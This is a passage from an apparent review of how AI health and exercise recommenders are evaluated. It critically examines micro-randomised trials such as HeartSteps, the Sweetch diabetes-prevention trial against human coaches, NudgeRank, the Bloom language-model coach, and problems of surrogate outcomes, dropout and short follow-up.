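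Yu and Qian (2024), in *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*, call this quantity a causal excursion effect because it compares two brief departures from the trial's schedule, leaving everything before them unchanged. The result therefore describes the effect of one more suggestion on someone who already gets several a day, and may not apply to an app that sends one a week.

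Researchers can also use the same design to increase engagement. Qian and colleagues describe a 30-day trial called SARA, which randomised inspirational messages and small rewards for young people who reported binge drinking or cannabis use. The outcome was whether they filled in the app's daily survey.

### Before-and-after comparisons

A simpler approach is to compare people's activity before and after they get an app. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, did this for eight people in the pilot of HeartSteps V2, a 90-day trial for adults with mildly raised blood pressure. Participants wore a Fitbit for a week without the app, then began receiving suggestions. Their average step count in the half hour after each decision point rose from 288 in the first week to 413 afterwards, with seven of the eight walking more.

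The increase may have other causes. A single week is a poor baseline, because anyone who was busy or ill that week would probably have walked more later anyway. The app also offered planning, weekly reflection and prompts to break up sitting, so even an increase caused by the app may not have come from the walking suggestions.

The size of the increase is another reason for doubt. The figure of 413 covers every moment after the first week, including those when the app sent nothing. If the app made suggestions at half of those moments and the suggestions caused the whole increase, each one would have added about 250 steps, roughly seven times the average effect in HeartSteps V1. Liao and colleagues present the comparison only as an initial assessment.

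Another trial, BariFit, tested text messages for people who had had weight-loss surgery. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity* that its 23 participants walked 1,866 more steps a day than before, but the randomised messages had no significant effect on steps taken soon after they arrived. Patients who are recovering from surgery and losing weight would probably walk more anyway, and other parts of the programme, such as daily step goals, may also have helped. With so few participants, the trial could also have missed a modest effect of the messages.

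### HeartSteps V1

The V1 trial enrolled 44 adults for 42 days, and the analysis covered 37 of them. The main results, published in 2018, compare each kind of suggestion with no suggestion. Participants averaged 253 steps per half hour.

| Suggestion | Average over the trial | At the start |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind | +35 steps (14%) | +167 steps (66%) |
| Walking | +59 steps (24%) | +271 steps (107%) |
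| Breaking up sitting | no detectable effect | not reported |

The average effect of both kinds of suggestion together narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), while the effect of walking suggestions alone passed it (p = 0.02). At first, a walking suggestion doubled the number of steps people took in the next half hour, but most of that effect disappeared within six weeks.

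Yu and Qian's reanalysis shows how fast. They fitted a straight line to the effect of walking suggestions on the logarithm of the step count:

$$\text{effect}_j = 0.730 - 0.005\,j.$$

At the start, the estimated effect is a 107% increase in walking, since $e^{0.73}$ is about 2.07. The fitted line reaches zero at decision point 146, after about four weeks. By the last day the estimate is a 27% reduction, probably because the model fits a straight line to the data. A more flexible model also found a decline. Even where suggestions worked best, such as on weekdays or when people had been sitting, they had a clear effect only up to about decision point 50, or day 10.

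The reanalysis also used step counts for each minute. People began to respond about 10 minutes after a suggestion, and the effect faded after 30 to 40 minutes. Suggestions raised step counts on weekdays but not at weekends. These findings could help designers decide when to send a message, but they come from many comparisons among only 37 people. The 6,137 available decision points made the averages for this group more precise, but they cannot show how people outside it would respond.

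### Longer trials: HeartSteps II and HabitWalk

HeartSteps II, a separate trial from V2, lasted a year and involved overweight but otherwise healthy adults in Southern California. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* (Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues, 2022) describes the plan, but gives the number of participants as 96 in one place and 60 in another. A learning algorithm randomised walking suggestions five times a day. The app could also send a prompt when someone had taken fewer than 150 steps in 40 minutes.

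A trial this long could show whether suggestions still work after several months, but the results so far don't settle this. De La Torre, El Mistiri and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior*, analysed 10 participants, selected partly because their data were fairly complete. They built a statistical model of each person's days instead of estimating the randomised effect of suggestions. The model assumes that the relationships between variables stay the same over time, so it can't detect a decline in the suggestions' effect.

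For all ten people, each extra message went with 13 to 26 more page views in the app that day. Some of the prompts asked people to complete surveys, so some of the extra views may come from people answering them. The evidence on walking is harder to use because there is probably a problem with the units or scaling. Among four of the five Hispanic or Latino participants, each extra page view went with about 7 to 11 more steps per minute of wearing the Fitbit. Over ten hours, that would be at least 4,000 more steps per extra page view.

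*HabitWalk* (Baretta, Gillmann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether messages could build a walking habit. Adults in Switzerland chose a daily cue, such as finishing lunch, and planned a 15-minute brisk walk after it. On each of 105 days, each person had a 50% chance of getting a reminder and, separately, a 50% chance of getting a morning task in which they wrote down their commitment to the walk. Every evening they rated how automatic the walk felt, from 1 to 5.

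Neither message had a detectable effect on daily steps. The estimated effect was 26 extra steps for reminders (95% interval −466 to 518) and 117 for the commitment task (−372 to 606). These intervals rule out very large effects but not useful ones. People took about 2,100 more steps on days when they recorded a walk, so walks were worth encouraging, but reminders did not clearly make them more likely.

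Baretta and colleagues tentatively conclude that the two messages strengthen habits when people receive both. In their model, the reminder changes habit strength by −0.05, the task changes it by −0.03, and receiving both adds a further 0.06. The total at the start of the trial is −0.02, so people who got both messages rated the habit no higher than people who got neither. The 0.06 was also not statistically significant in some of their alternative analyses.

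Daily randomisation is not well suited to studying habits either. A habit forms over weeks, so a reminder on Monday may affect Thursday's rating whether or not there is a reminder on Thursday. Comparing days with and without reminders would miss much of that effect. To measure it, researchers would need to give some people reminders for the whole trial and others none.

Missing data are also a problem. Of the 40 people who started the main phase, 12 asked to stop, and the team excluded 16 from the analysis because they had rated their habit too rarely in the first 66 days. People who found the app annoying may be overrepresented among those excluded. When the team included all 40, reminders had a negative effect on habit strength.

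### Mixed results across trials

Yang and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of just-in-time adaptive interventions, programmes that use current data about a person to decide when and how to support them. Seven were micro-randomised trials. They counted four of these as positive and three as showing no difference.

| Participants | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 37 inactive adults (HeartSteps V1) | Steps in 30 minutes | +59 after walking suggestions |
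| 108 heart patients | Steps in 60 minutes | +10% with Apple devices and +17% with Fitbits, in the initial phase |
| 1,779 medical interns | Daily steps | +106 in weeks with a competition |
| Couples living together (sample of 76) | Active minutes a day | +11 for the person who got the messages |
| 23 people after weight-loss surgery (BariFit) | Steps soon after a message | No significant effect |
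| 287 adults with high blood pressure | Steps in 60 minutes | No significant effect overall; +4% among less active people |
| 25 pairs of parents and young children | Activity and sitting | No significant effect |

The review describes all four positive results as changes within 30 to 60 minutes of a prompt, but two of them are daily outcomes, and the trial of interns tested week-long competitions. That leaves two trials in which a message clearly increased steps within the hour. HabitWalk is not included. Two of the three trials that found no difference were very small, so they are weak evidence that messages have no effect.

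The review also pooled four conventional trials, which randomise people rather than moments. On average, people with an adaptive programme walked 534 more steps a day than people without one, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −79 to 1,147, so the true average difference could be zero. I-squared was 85%, meaning that about 85% of the variation between the four results reflects real differences between the trials rather than chance. This average is therefore a poor guide to what any particular app would do.

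The individual results ranged from −202 to +1,327 steps a day. The highest came from a trial of 39 older adults in which the comparison group watched an educational video, and the lowest from a trial in which the comparison group had a step-counting app. Yang and colleagues suspect that adaptive programmes add little to simpler digital tools. This is plausible, but in the other two trials the programmes added 371 and 489 steps a day even though the comparison groups also had Fitbits.

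### Habituation and burden

Frequent messages can cause habituation, in which people respond less and may stop noticing notifications altogether. Messages can also burden people with effort or irritation, which can lead them to silence the app or stop using it. Qian and colleagues therefore recommend sending the fewest messages that achieve the desired effect.

HeartSteps V1 shows how hard it is to judge how many suggestions to send. Its designers wanted people to see two a day, but participants in pilot testing missed about one a day because their phones were in a bag or coat pocket. The designers therefore raised the average number sent to three. Someone who kept their phone on the desk could then see all three.

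Other trials have also found that effects shrink. In *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, a six-week trial with 93 students, sending a message initially raised daily steps by 729, but the increase became smaller over time. Yu and Qian modelled V1 minute by minute and found that prompts to break up sitting had a larger effect at first than walking suggestions, but that it wore off sooner. They suspect that people got used to these prompts particularly quickly and suggest varying the wording.

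A decline over time may have causes other than repetition. Enthusiasm for a new app may fade however few messages it sends, and the weather or people's work may change during a trial. Random differences in how many messages people recently received give better evidence about the effect of repetition. In V1, suggestions seemed to work less well when people had recently received many of them, which is consistent with habituation or burden.

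The estimates may also understate burden. Participants in V1 could switch suggestions off for up to eight hours, and those hours counted as unavailable. If messages annoyed someone into silencing the app, the analysis would drop the moments when they were least willing to respond.

### Counting the future cost of a message

An algorithm that maximises steps over the next half hour will send a suggestion whenever it expects any benefit at all, even if that makes later suggestions less effective. Liao and colleagues designed theirs to compare the immediate benefit with a future cost. It first keeps a running total of recent messages, called the dosage:

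$$X_{t+1} = 0.95\,X_t + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the app has sent a message since the last decision point,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Someone who starts at zero and gets five messages in a row has a dosage of about 4.5. If the messages then stop, the dosage halves in just under three days.

Each night the algorithm uses this total to estimate two quantities: $H(x,0)$, the future activity it expects after staying silent at dosage $x$, and $H(x,1)$, the future activity it expects after sending a message. The cost of a message is the difference,

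$$\eta(x) = \gamma\,[H(x,0) - H(x,1)],$$

where $\gamma$ determines how much the future counts. The probability of sending a suggestion is the probability that its immediate benefit exceeds $\eta(x)$, but never less than 10% or more than 80%. These limits keep enough randomness for researchers to estimate effects afterwards.

For example, suppose the algorithm estimates an immediate benefit of 0.15 on the logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.10:

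| Future cost | Chance that the benefit is greater | Probability of sending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 80% |
| 0.12 | 62% | 62% |
| 0.30 | 7% | 10% |

In simulations based on V1, this algorithm did better for 29 of 37 people than one that considered only the next half hour. Some of the improvement may have come from another difference, a safeguard against errors in predicting how much people walk without suggestions.

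In the V2 pilot, one participant's response to suggestions began to weaken around 10 July, but the algorithm did not start sending fewer until about 16 July. The algorithm estimated that suggestions had stopped helping another participant, but still sent them with a probability of 20% to 40%. Liao and colleagues concluded that this was probably too often and began revising the algorithm.

The 2026 ADAPT simulations discussed earlier also gave only mixed support to planning ahead. A dosage total may also be too simple, because it counts a message that someone acted on the same as one they ignored. That difference seemed to matter for later willingness in the trial that Pulick and colleagues analysed.

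Liao and colleagues' algorithm also measures the harm from a suggestion only in lost steps. If a suggestion makes someone feel guilty or aggravates a sore knee, the algorithm records no harm unless the person later walks less.

### From the next half hour to lasting activity

Even a real proximal effect can be too small to matter. People in V1 were available at about 80% of decision points, so they got roughly 2.4 suggestions a day. Each suggestion added 35 steps, for a total of 84 a day, which is less than a minute of brisk walking.

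People may also shift their activity instead of increasing it. Suppose a lunchtime suggestion gets someone to walk 300 extra steps, but they then cut their usual evening walk short by 300 because they have already been out. The trial records a gain of 300 after lunch, but the day's total has not changed. Qian and colleagues call this compensatory behaviour and list it as one reason a proximal gain may not lead to a distal one. The opposite can also happen. If a good walk at lunch encourages someone to go out again after dinner, the gain in the half-hour count would be smaller than the gain for the day.

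Yu and Qian's results allow a rough check of whether people made up for extra walking by walking less later in the hour. Walking suggestions raised the 30-minute step count by about 22%. If they had no effect on the next 30 minutes, the increase over the full hour should be about half as large, or 11%. The estimate was 14%, so there is no sign that people walked less in the second half hour. But the 95% interval runs from about −5% to 38%, so the result was not statistically significant, although the paper's text describes it as significant. An hour is also too short to show whether people walked less later in the day, for example by skipping an evening walk.

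Daily totals would show whether messages add activity or only shift it within the day. The early gain of 729 steps among students suggests that messages can increase a whole day's activity, at least for a while, whereas HabitWalk found no clear daily effect. Neither result rules out shifts between days, such as a long walk on Tuesday followed by less walking on Wednesday.

Two pairs of trials in the review by Yang and colleagues show that a programme can have a short-term effect without a longer-term one, or the reverse. Among heart patients, messages initially raised steps within the hour, but the programme made no significant difference to steps after three or six months. Among adults with high blood pressure, notifications had no significant overall effect within the hour, yet people with the programme walked 489 more steps a day than people without it. Each pair probably comes from a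 single study, because the micro-randomised samples of 108 and 287 people nearly match the groups of 112 and 298 who got the full programme in the conventional trials.

The heart patients may have compensated at other times, or the early effect may have worn off. The people with high blood pressure may have benefited from parts of the programme that were present whether or not a notification arrived. Researchers cannot detect such a benefit by comparing moments within the same person. They have to compare people who have the programme with people who don't, and follow both groups long enough to see changes in health.

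## Trials that randomise people and measure health and wellbeing

The best way to compare people with and without a programme is to assign them at random. In a large trial, the two groups will be similar at the start, so a later difference is good evidence of the whole programme's effects, including those that build up slowly. Such trials are rare. Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, found 11 studies of AI programmes for people at risk of diabetes. Ten tested commercial products, and only one was a randomised trial.

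### An app against human coaches

Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) report that trial in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*. The trial enrolled 368 adults in Baltimore and in Reading, Pennsylvania, who were overweight or obese and had prediabetes, meaning that their blood sugar was high but below the level that counts as diabetes. The researchers referred 183 to an app called Sweetch and 185 to a year-long course with human coaches, which met by video because of the pandemic.

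Sweetch, which came with a digital scale, tracked weight and activity, offered lessons, and sent notifications about exercise, food and weight. A reinforcement-learning algorithm tailored the notifications using data such as the user's location, calendar and recent activity. Users could switch notifications off but not change their timing or frequency, according to the trial's protocol, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024).

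Participants met the health goal if, after 12 months, they had done at least one of the following:

- lost at least 5% of their body weight
- lost at least 4% and averaged at least 150 minutes of physical activity a week
- lowered their HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over two to three months, by at least 0.2 percentage points.

Anyone whose HbA1c reached 6.5%, the threshold for diabetes, counted as missing the goal.

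| Result | App (183 people) | Human coaches (185 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed it | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Met the health goal | 31.7% | 31.9% |

The abstract of the review by Ekwunife and colleagues gives 12.6% and 12.4% for the combined goal. These figures conflict with the trial's own report and probably describe only one part of the goal.

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) discloses that the app's maker and the coached programmes were paid for their services. They took no part in analysing the data.

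### What "non-inferior" means

Mathioudakis and colleagues concluded that the app was non-inferior to the coaches. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than an established one by more than a margin set in advance, which here was 15 percentage points. If $p_a$ and $p_c$ are the success rates with the app and with coaches, and $n_a$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of people, the usual lower limit for the difference is

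$$L = (p_a - p_c) - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_a(1-p_a)}{n_a} + \frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{n_c}}.$$

The app passes if $L$ is above −15 points. The observed difference was −0.2 points and the second term is 8.0, so $L$ is −8.2, which matches the published figure.

The result makes it unlikely that the app is more than about 8 points worse than coaching, but does not show that the two are equally good. A conventional 95% interval runs from about −10 to +9 points, so either programme could be moderately better.

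The margin was also generous, since 15 points is nearly half of the coaches' success rate. The app would still have passed if only 46 of its users, or 25%, had met the goal. A stricter margin would have required a much larger trial. The team assumed a success rate of 50%, which gives the largest sample, and calculated the number of people needed in each group as

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (1.645 + 0.842)^2}{0.15^2} \approx 138.$$

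They raised this to 184 to allow for dropout. Halving the margin to 7.5 points would have quadrupled the required sample size to about 550 per group, before allowing for dropout.

Matching the coaches matters only if the coaches helped. An earlier meta-analysis, cited in the protocol, suggests that they did, as it found that programmes of this kind cut new cases of diabetes by 41% compared with usual care. But this trial had no group without a programme, so it can't show how many people would have met the goal without one.

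HbA1c may fall by a meaningful amount without an automated programme. *Alive-PD*, an earlier trial described in *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care*, compared such a programme with usual care for six months. HbA1c fell by an average of 0.26 points with the programme and 0.18 points with usual care. The fall under usual care was nearly the 0.2 points that counted as success in the Sweetch trial.

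### More participation, same health result

The app attracted and kept more people, but the extra participation was too small to make a visible difference to the number whose health improved. If starting a programme raised a person's chance of meeting the goal by 20 percentage points, the app's extra starters, about 11 per 100 people, would produce about two more successes per 100. The trial could not have detected a difference that small, because its estimate was uncertain by nearly 10 points in either direction.

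The gap in completion may also be partly due to how the protocol defined completion for each group, since using an app at some point in a week is easier than attending a class. People in the coached group had to attend at least eight sessions in the first six months and stay for at least nine months. App users needed eight weeks of engagement in the first six months, with at least nine months between installing the app and last using it.

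The difference in how many people started is more convincing, and might be wider in ordinary practice. The trial made coached courses easier to start, because the researchers paid for them and stopped enrolling people whenever no course was due to begin within 30 days. Even so, people in the coached group typically waited 26 days to begin, compared with 11 in the app group, according to EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients*.

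Another possibility is that the app reached more people but helped each of them less. Assuming that everyone who met the goal had started their programme, 34% of those who started the app met it, compared with 39% of those who started the coaches' programme. But these groups may differ, because the app probably drew in some people who would never have joined a class, and they may have been less determined to lose weight. Only comparing everyone assigned to each programme keeps the benefit of randomisation.

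Participants engaged more with the app, but EMJ reports that the coached programme scored higher in every area of a 30-item questionnaire, with the largest gap in overall satisfaction. In the app group, 46.5% would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5% of the coached group would have preferred the app. An evaluator would therefore favour the app on engagement, the coaches on satisfaction and neither on health.

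### Why heavy users of the app did better

Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026), in *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, looked only at the app group. They counted the days on which each of 151 people opened the app in the first 11 months, then divided the people into thirds by that count. Light users opened it on 49 days or fewer and heavy users on more than 175.

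Heavy users had 2.59 times the odds of meeting the health goal (95% interval 1.11 to 6.01). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For example, if 30% of light users met the goal, this would mean that 53% of heavy users did (interval 32% to 72%). Heavy use was also associated with more weight loss and lower HbA1c, but not with more physical activity. Moderate use was not clearly associated with improvement in any outcome.

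This does not contradict the main trial, because the two analyses compare different people. The trial compared groups formed by chance, whereas the heavy users selected themselves. Motivation alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose that 60% of highly motivated people meet the goal and 20% of others do, however much they use the app:

| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Highly motivated | 24 of 40 succeed | 6 of 10 succeed |
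| Less motivated | 2 of 10 succeed | 8 of 40 succeed |
| Total | 26 of 50 (52%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |

The odds ratio is 2.8, slightly higher than in the real data, even though using the app helped nobody. If equally motivated people in the coached group also succeeded without needing much help, the two programmes would still have equal results.

In the real study, heavy users had a median age of 65, compared with 52 for light users, and a lower starting weight for their height. Lalani and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for starting weight, HbA1c and activity. However, too few participants succeeded for them to adjust for age or education as well, and they had no measure of motivation.

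The causation may also be reversed. People who are losing weight have a good reason to open an app that plots their weight, and those who are gaining may prefer not to look. Lalani and colleagues raise this possibility and say readers should not treat the association as causal.

A better test would randomly choose half of the app's users to get extra encouragement to open it, then compare the average health of the two halves, including people who ignored the encouragement. If more use improves health, the encouraged half should do better. The result could still be misleading if the encouragement itself prompted people to exercise.

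Days of use are also a poor measure of exposure to this recommender, because its notifications could influence people who never opened the app and would therefore count as unengaged.

### Nudges to 85,000 people in Singapore

NudgeRank, a recommender made by the company CueZen, sends exercise prompts through a health app in Singapore. Chiam, Lim and Teredesai (*NudgeRank*, 2024) compared 84,764 people who received its prompts for 12 weeks with 84,903 who received none. They analysed people who had also joined a nutrition programme separately from those who had not.

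| | Activity programme only | Activity and nutrition programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 14,901 | 154,766 |
| Daily steps at the start, with nudges | 3,153 | 4,159 |
| Daily steps at the start, without nudges | 3,138 | 4,154 |
| Daily steps during the trial, with nudges | 3,088 | 3,900 |
| Daily steps during the trial, without nudges | 2,909 | 3,827 |
| Difference during the trial | +6.17% | +1.89% |

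The paper's abstract gives only the 6.17%, and its main text applies that figure to all 169,667 people. The appendix shows that the figure comes from the smaller group, which was 9% of the total. Weighting both results by group size gives an average gain of about 82 steps a day, or 2.2%.

Steps fell during the trial both with and without nudges, in both columns of the table, so the nudges seem to have slowed a decline. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made them look harmful. The paper calls the study an A/B test and says the nudges went to randomly selected users, but it describes the comparison group as "matched" and does not explain how the team assigned people to groups. The groups had very similar steps, ages and devices at the start, which makes a serious imbalance less likely.

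Chiam and colleagues also found that people who opened more nudges walked more:

| Nudges opened in 12 weeks | Average daily steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,491 |
| 1 | 3,213 |
| 2 | 3,588 |
| 3 or more | 4,445 |

They call this a dose-response relationship, which suggests that the nudges were responsible, but most of the difference must have another explanation. The top and bottom rows differ by 1,954 steps, about 24 times the average difference between people with and without nudges. People who enjoy walking probably check a fitness app more often, and some of the nudges congratulate them for the steps they take. Someone who stops wearing their tracker will record few steps and has little reason to open a message about their step count.

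People may not need to open a nudge for it to work. The paper describes daily nudges, but the 1.12 million it reports come to only about 13 per person over the 12 weeks, and people opened fewer than two of those on average. If the opened nudges caused the whole gain, each one would have had to change behaviour for weeks. It seems more likely that some people read the notification on their lock screen and acted on it.

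The study also does not show whether higher precision leads to more walking. The team chose the model with the highest precision at three, 0.065, over a simpler one that scored 0.045, and then compared the chosen model with no nudges. To learn whether the extra precision was useful, they would have had to give the simpler model to another group.

### A language-model coach

Bloom, an exercise app from Stanford University, includes a coach based on a large language model. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a four-week study in which they randomly assigned 26 people to the full app and 28 to a version without the language model. Both versions had weekly plans, reminders and a picture of a garden that grew as people completed their workouts.

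| Change during the study | With the coach | Without the coach |
|---|---|---|
| Share doing at least 150 minutes of activity a week | 31% to 74% | 41% to 71% |
| Belief that current activity benefits health (1–5) | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Satisfaction with activity (1–5) | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| View of exercise as enjoyable (1–5) | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Confidence in being able to exercise | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rating of the app's usability (0–100) | −11.6 | −4.7 |

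The first row appears to favour the coach, but on all four measures from participants' watches (steps, distance, exercise time and energy burned), the estimated average gain was smaller in the group with the coach. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the study was too small to settle the matter. The choice of measure can change which group appears to do better, because a person who goes from 140 to 160 minutes crosses the threshold while one who goes from 20 to 120 does not.

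Jörke and colleagues conclude that language models may be better at changing attitudes than at increasing activity in the short term, and that better attitudes may help people stay active. This is a reasonable hypothesis for a longer trial, but they did not test the survey differences for statistical significance, and the differences are modest for groups of this size.

It is also unclear whether all the changes in attitude are good for health. People who become more satisfied with their activity without doing more than the comparison group may be kinder to themselves and more likely to continue, or they may feel less need to improve. One participant complained that the coach was "talking me out of doing the work". A trial would need to follow people for longer to show which reaction is more common.

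People with the coach spent more than five times as long in the app, though some of that time went on conversation that the other version did not offer. Again, a large difference in engagement came with no detectable difference in activity.

Across both groups, participants walked 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before the study. As in the HeartSteps V2 pilot, this gain may have other causes. The participants had volunteered for an exercise study, received at least $126 and answered weekly surveys. The study also took place in May and June, when some of them would probably have been more active than in the preceding months anyway.

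### Separating the recommendations from everything else

A trial of a whole programme tests the recommendations together with every other feature. Sweetch's users were less likely to credit the recommendations than the digital scale. Of the 128 who answered a survey after a year, 64 agreed that the scale had helped them reach their goals, and 37 agreed that the notifications had. People can misjudge what helped them, but the trial provides no evidence that the algorithm contributed anything beyond the scale and the graphs.

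A trial with more groups can separate these effects. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial at Google, reported in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*. They assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to one of four groups: no nudges, nudges picked at random, nudges picked by a fixed strategy, or nudges whose content and timing a reinforcement-learning algorithm personalised. Comparing random nudges with no nudges shows the effect of messages without personalisation. Comparing the algorithm with the fixed strategy shows whether learning adds anything, which the trials of Sweetch and NudgeRank could not show.

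A weaker, non-randomised study in India compared AI-personalised WhatsApp messages with unchanging ones. Ekwunife and colleagues report that it found no advantage for personalisation in body mass index or physical activity. The analysis left out 34 people in the comparison group who never started. Excluding such people from only one group tends to make that group's results look better, so the study may have missed a small benefit from personalisation.

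For diet recommenders, too, accurate predictions help only if they lead to a better diet than ordinary advice would. Algorithms can predict with good accuracy how a person's blood sugar will respond to a meal. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* describes a trial by Ben-Yacov and colleagues that randomly assigned 225 adults with prediabetes to a diet based on such predictions or to a Mediterranean diet.

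| Change over six months | Predicted diet | Mediterranean diet |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a day with blood sugar above 140 mg/dL | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| HbA1c, in percentage points | −0.16 | −0.08 |

Both differences were statistically significant and lasted until 12 months. The larger one was in the measure the diet was designed to improve. The difference in HbA1c was 0.08 points, less than half of what counted as success in the Sweetch trial.

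People on the predicted diet also had an app linked to a glucose sensor and frequent contact with the programme, so these results do not show that accurate prediction was responsible. Seeing their own blood sugar rise after a bowl of rice may have influenced them more than the algorithm did. To isolate the effect of the predictions, researchers could give both groups the sensor and the app but base one group's diet on standard advice.

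Better blood sugar control also doesn't guarantee more weight loss. A meal of cheese and nuts raises blood sugar very little but contains a lot of energy. A system that ranked meals only by predicted glucose could therefore recommend food that makes people gain weight, so evaluators have to measure weight separately.

### Wellbeing as the main outcome

Trials of health recommenders seldom make wellbeing their main outcome. The Sweetch protocol included a five-question wellbeing scale at the start, six months and 12 months, but only as a secondary measure, so it was not used to judge whether the app worked.

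Bidargaddi and colleagues ran one of the few trials that randomised people and measured their wellbeing. The trial tested a service that recommended mental-health apps, comparing groups of 192 and 195 people after four weeks. It is one of the six randomised trials in the review by De Croon and colleagues.

An effect on wellbeing would be hard to detect in such a trial, because the service improves wellbeing only if people install a recommended app, keep using it and benefit from it. Suppose half the users install an app, half of those keep using it, and the app improves their wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically vary.) The average improvement across everyone offered the service would be only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075 standard deviations.

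The smallest average difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly $2.8\sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_2}$ standard deviations, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups. Ignoring dropout and any precision gained from repeated measurements, this gives:

| Trial | People in each group | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 26 and 28 | 0.76 |
| Mental-health app recommender | 192 and 195 | 0.28 |
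| PEARL | about 3,400 | 0.07 |
| NudgeRank | about 85,000 | 0.01 |

The trial of the mental-health service would therefore probably miss an effect of 0.075, even though an effect of that size might make a cheap service used by millions of people worthwhile. Very large trials, by contrast, can detect effects that are real but too small for any user to notice. NudgeRank's average gain of 82 steps a day may be an example.

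### Surrogate outcomes

A surrogate outcome is a measurement used in place of the result people care about. The Sweetch trial used weight, activity and HbA1c as surrogate outcomes for diabetes. An editorial published with the trial lists this among the trial's main limitations, according to ConscienHealth's summary, *Can AI Replace Human Coaches for Diabetes Prevention?* (2025).

The researchers used surrogates because a trial that counted diabetes cases would have needed many participants. About 10% of people with prediabetes develop diabetes each year, according to the protocol. If a programme reduced that to 5.9%, in line with the earlier meta-analysis, a one-year trial would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from no programme. Showing that two effective programmes prevent diabetes equally well would take far more people.

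Weight and HbA1c are good surrogates by the standards of this field. They are physical measurements taken by trained staff, and people whose weight and blood sugar fall generally have a lower risk of diabetes. Step counts are less directly related to health, and app use even less so. But even a good surrogate can mislead when someone improves it in an unusual way. For example, a person who loses 5% of their weight by crash dieting in the final month meets the goal as fully as one who has eaten well all year.

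Combining several surrogates is also difficult because they may not reduce risk equally. The Sweetch trial counted a 5% weight loss and a 0.2-point fall in HbA1c as the same success. Many participants could also meet the activity requirement without doing more. In the analysis by Lalani and colleagues, the median person was active for 250 minutes a week at the start, well above the 150 minutes required. The results were consistent across the separate parts of the goal, which makes it less likely that one part hid an important difference.

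### People who leave or never enter

Dropout can reverse a trial's result. Suppose a trial assigns 100 people to an app and 100 to a coach. After a year, 60 people from the app group return and 30 of them have met the goal, while 90 people from the coached group return and 36 of them have met it. Among those who returned, the app looks better, 50% to 40%. Among everyone assigned, it looks worse, 30% to 36%, if we assume that nobody who dropped out met the goal.

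Mathioudakis and colleagues included everyone assigned to each programme in their main analysis. Their later analysis of heavy and light users left out 32 of the 183 people in the app group, including those without results at 12 months and those who had started medication that could affect the outcome. The survey of useful features covered only 128 people. Those who found the notifications irritating and gave up were probably less likely to answer, so even the poor rating for notifications may be too favourable.

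The trial excluded anyone with a medical condition that made moderate activity difficult, a recent heart attack or stroke, or a diagnosed eating disorder, so some of the people most at risk from bad exercise advice never took part. These precautions were sensible, but they mean the results give little evidence of how the app would work for someone like Carl, the invented cyclist with the injured knee. According to the editorial that ConscienHealth summarises, the participants were also relatively motivated and comfortable with technology.

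### Short trials and changing products

A year is a long follow-up in this field. Bloom and the mental-health recommender had four weeks, and NudgeRank had 12. In *HeartSteps V1*, the effect of walking suggestions had disappeared after about four weeks, so a trial that stopped then could show a benefit that was already ending. Between 30% and 40% of people with prediabetes develop diabetes within ten years, and no trial described here lasted long enough to show whether a recommender changes that figure.

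*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) covers 54 randomised trials of medical AI, none of which followed people for more than 12 months. Forty reported a positive result, but 12 of the 54 compared the AI system with no treatment or a waiting list, which is an easier test than comparing it with a human coach. No two trials tested the same system in the same clinical setting, so none of the results had been directly repeated.

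A trial's result is hard to repeat when the product keeps changing. Sweetch's maker could update the app during the trial, which ran from 2021 to 2024. It added an educational library and replaced users' own ratings of their meals with a food log that could recognise dishes from photographs. People who joined at different times may have used noticeably different versions of the app, and the result of 31.7% is an average over all of them. The plans for future work in Mathioudakis (2026), *AI for Diabetes Prevention*, a talk on the trial, include a version of Sweetch with a large language model, which the tested app did not have.

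Recording which version of the software each person used is more practical than freezing it for three years, which would make the result easier to interpret but would test a product that nobody could still buy. Because the trial kept randomising people as they joined, researchers could compare the app with the coaches separately among early and late joiners, though each comparison would be less precise. A company that makes a major change could also keep a random group of users on the old version for several months and measure weight and blood sugar as well as clicks.

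## Questionnaires on wellbeing and user agency

Evaluators have to ask runners whether a month of hard training felt worthwhile and whether they followed the plan willingly, because a step counter cannot measure either. Several good questionnaires exist, but each covers a narrower idea than "wellbeing" or "agency", so an evaluator can easily choose one that misses the recommender's effect.

### Feeling good, being satisfied, functioning well and being healthy

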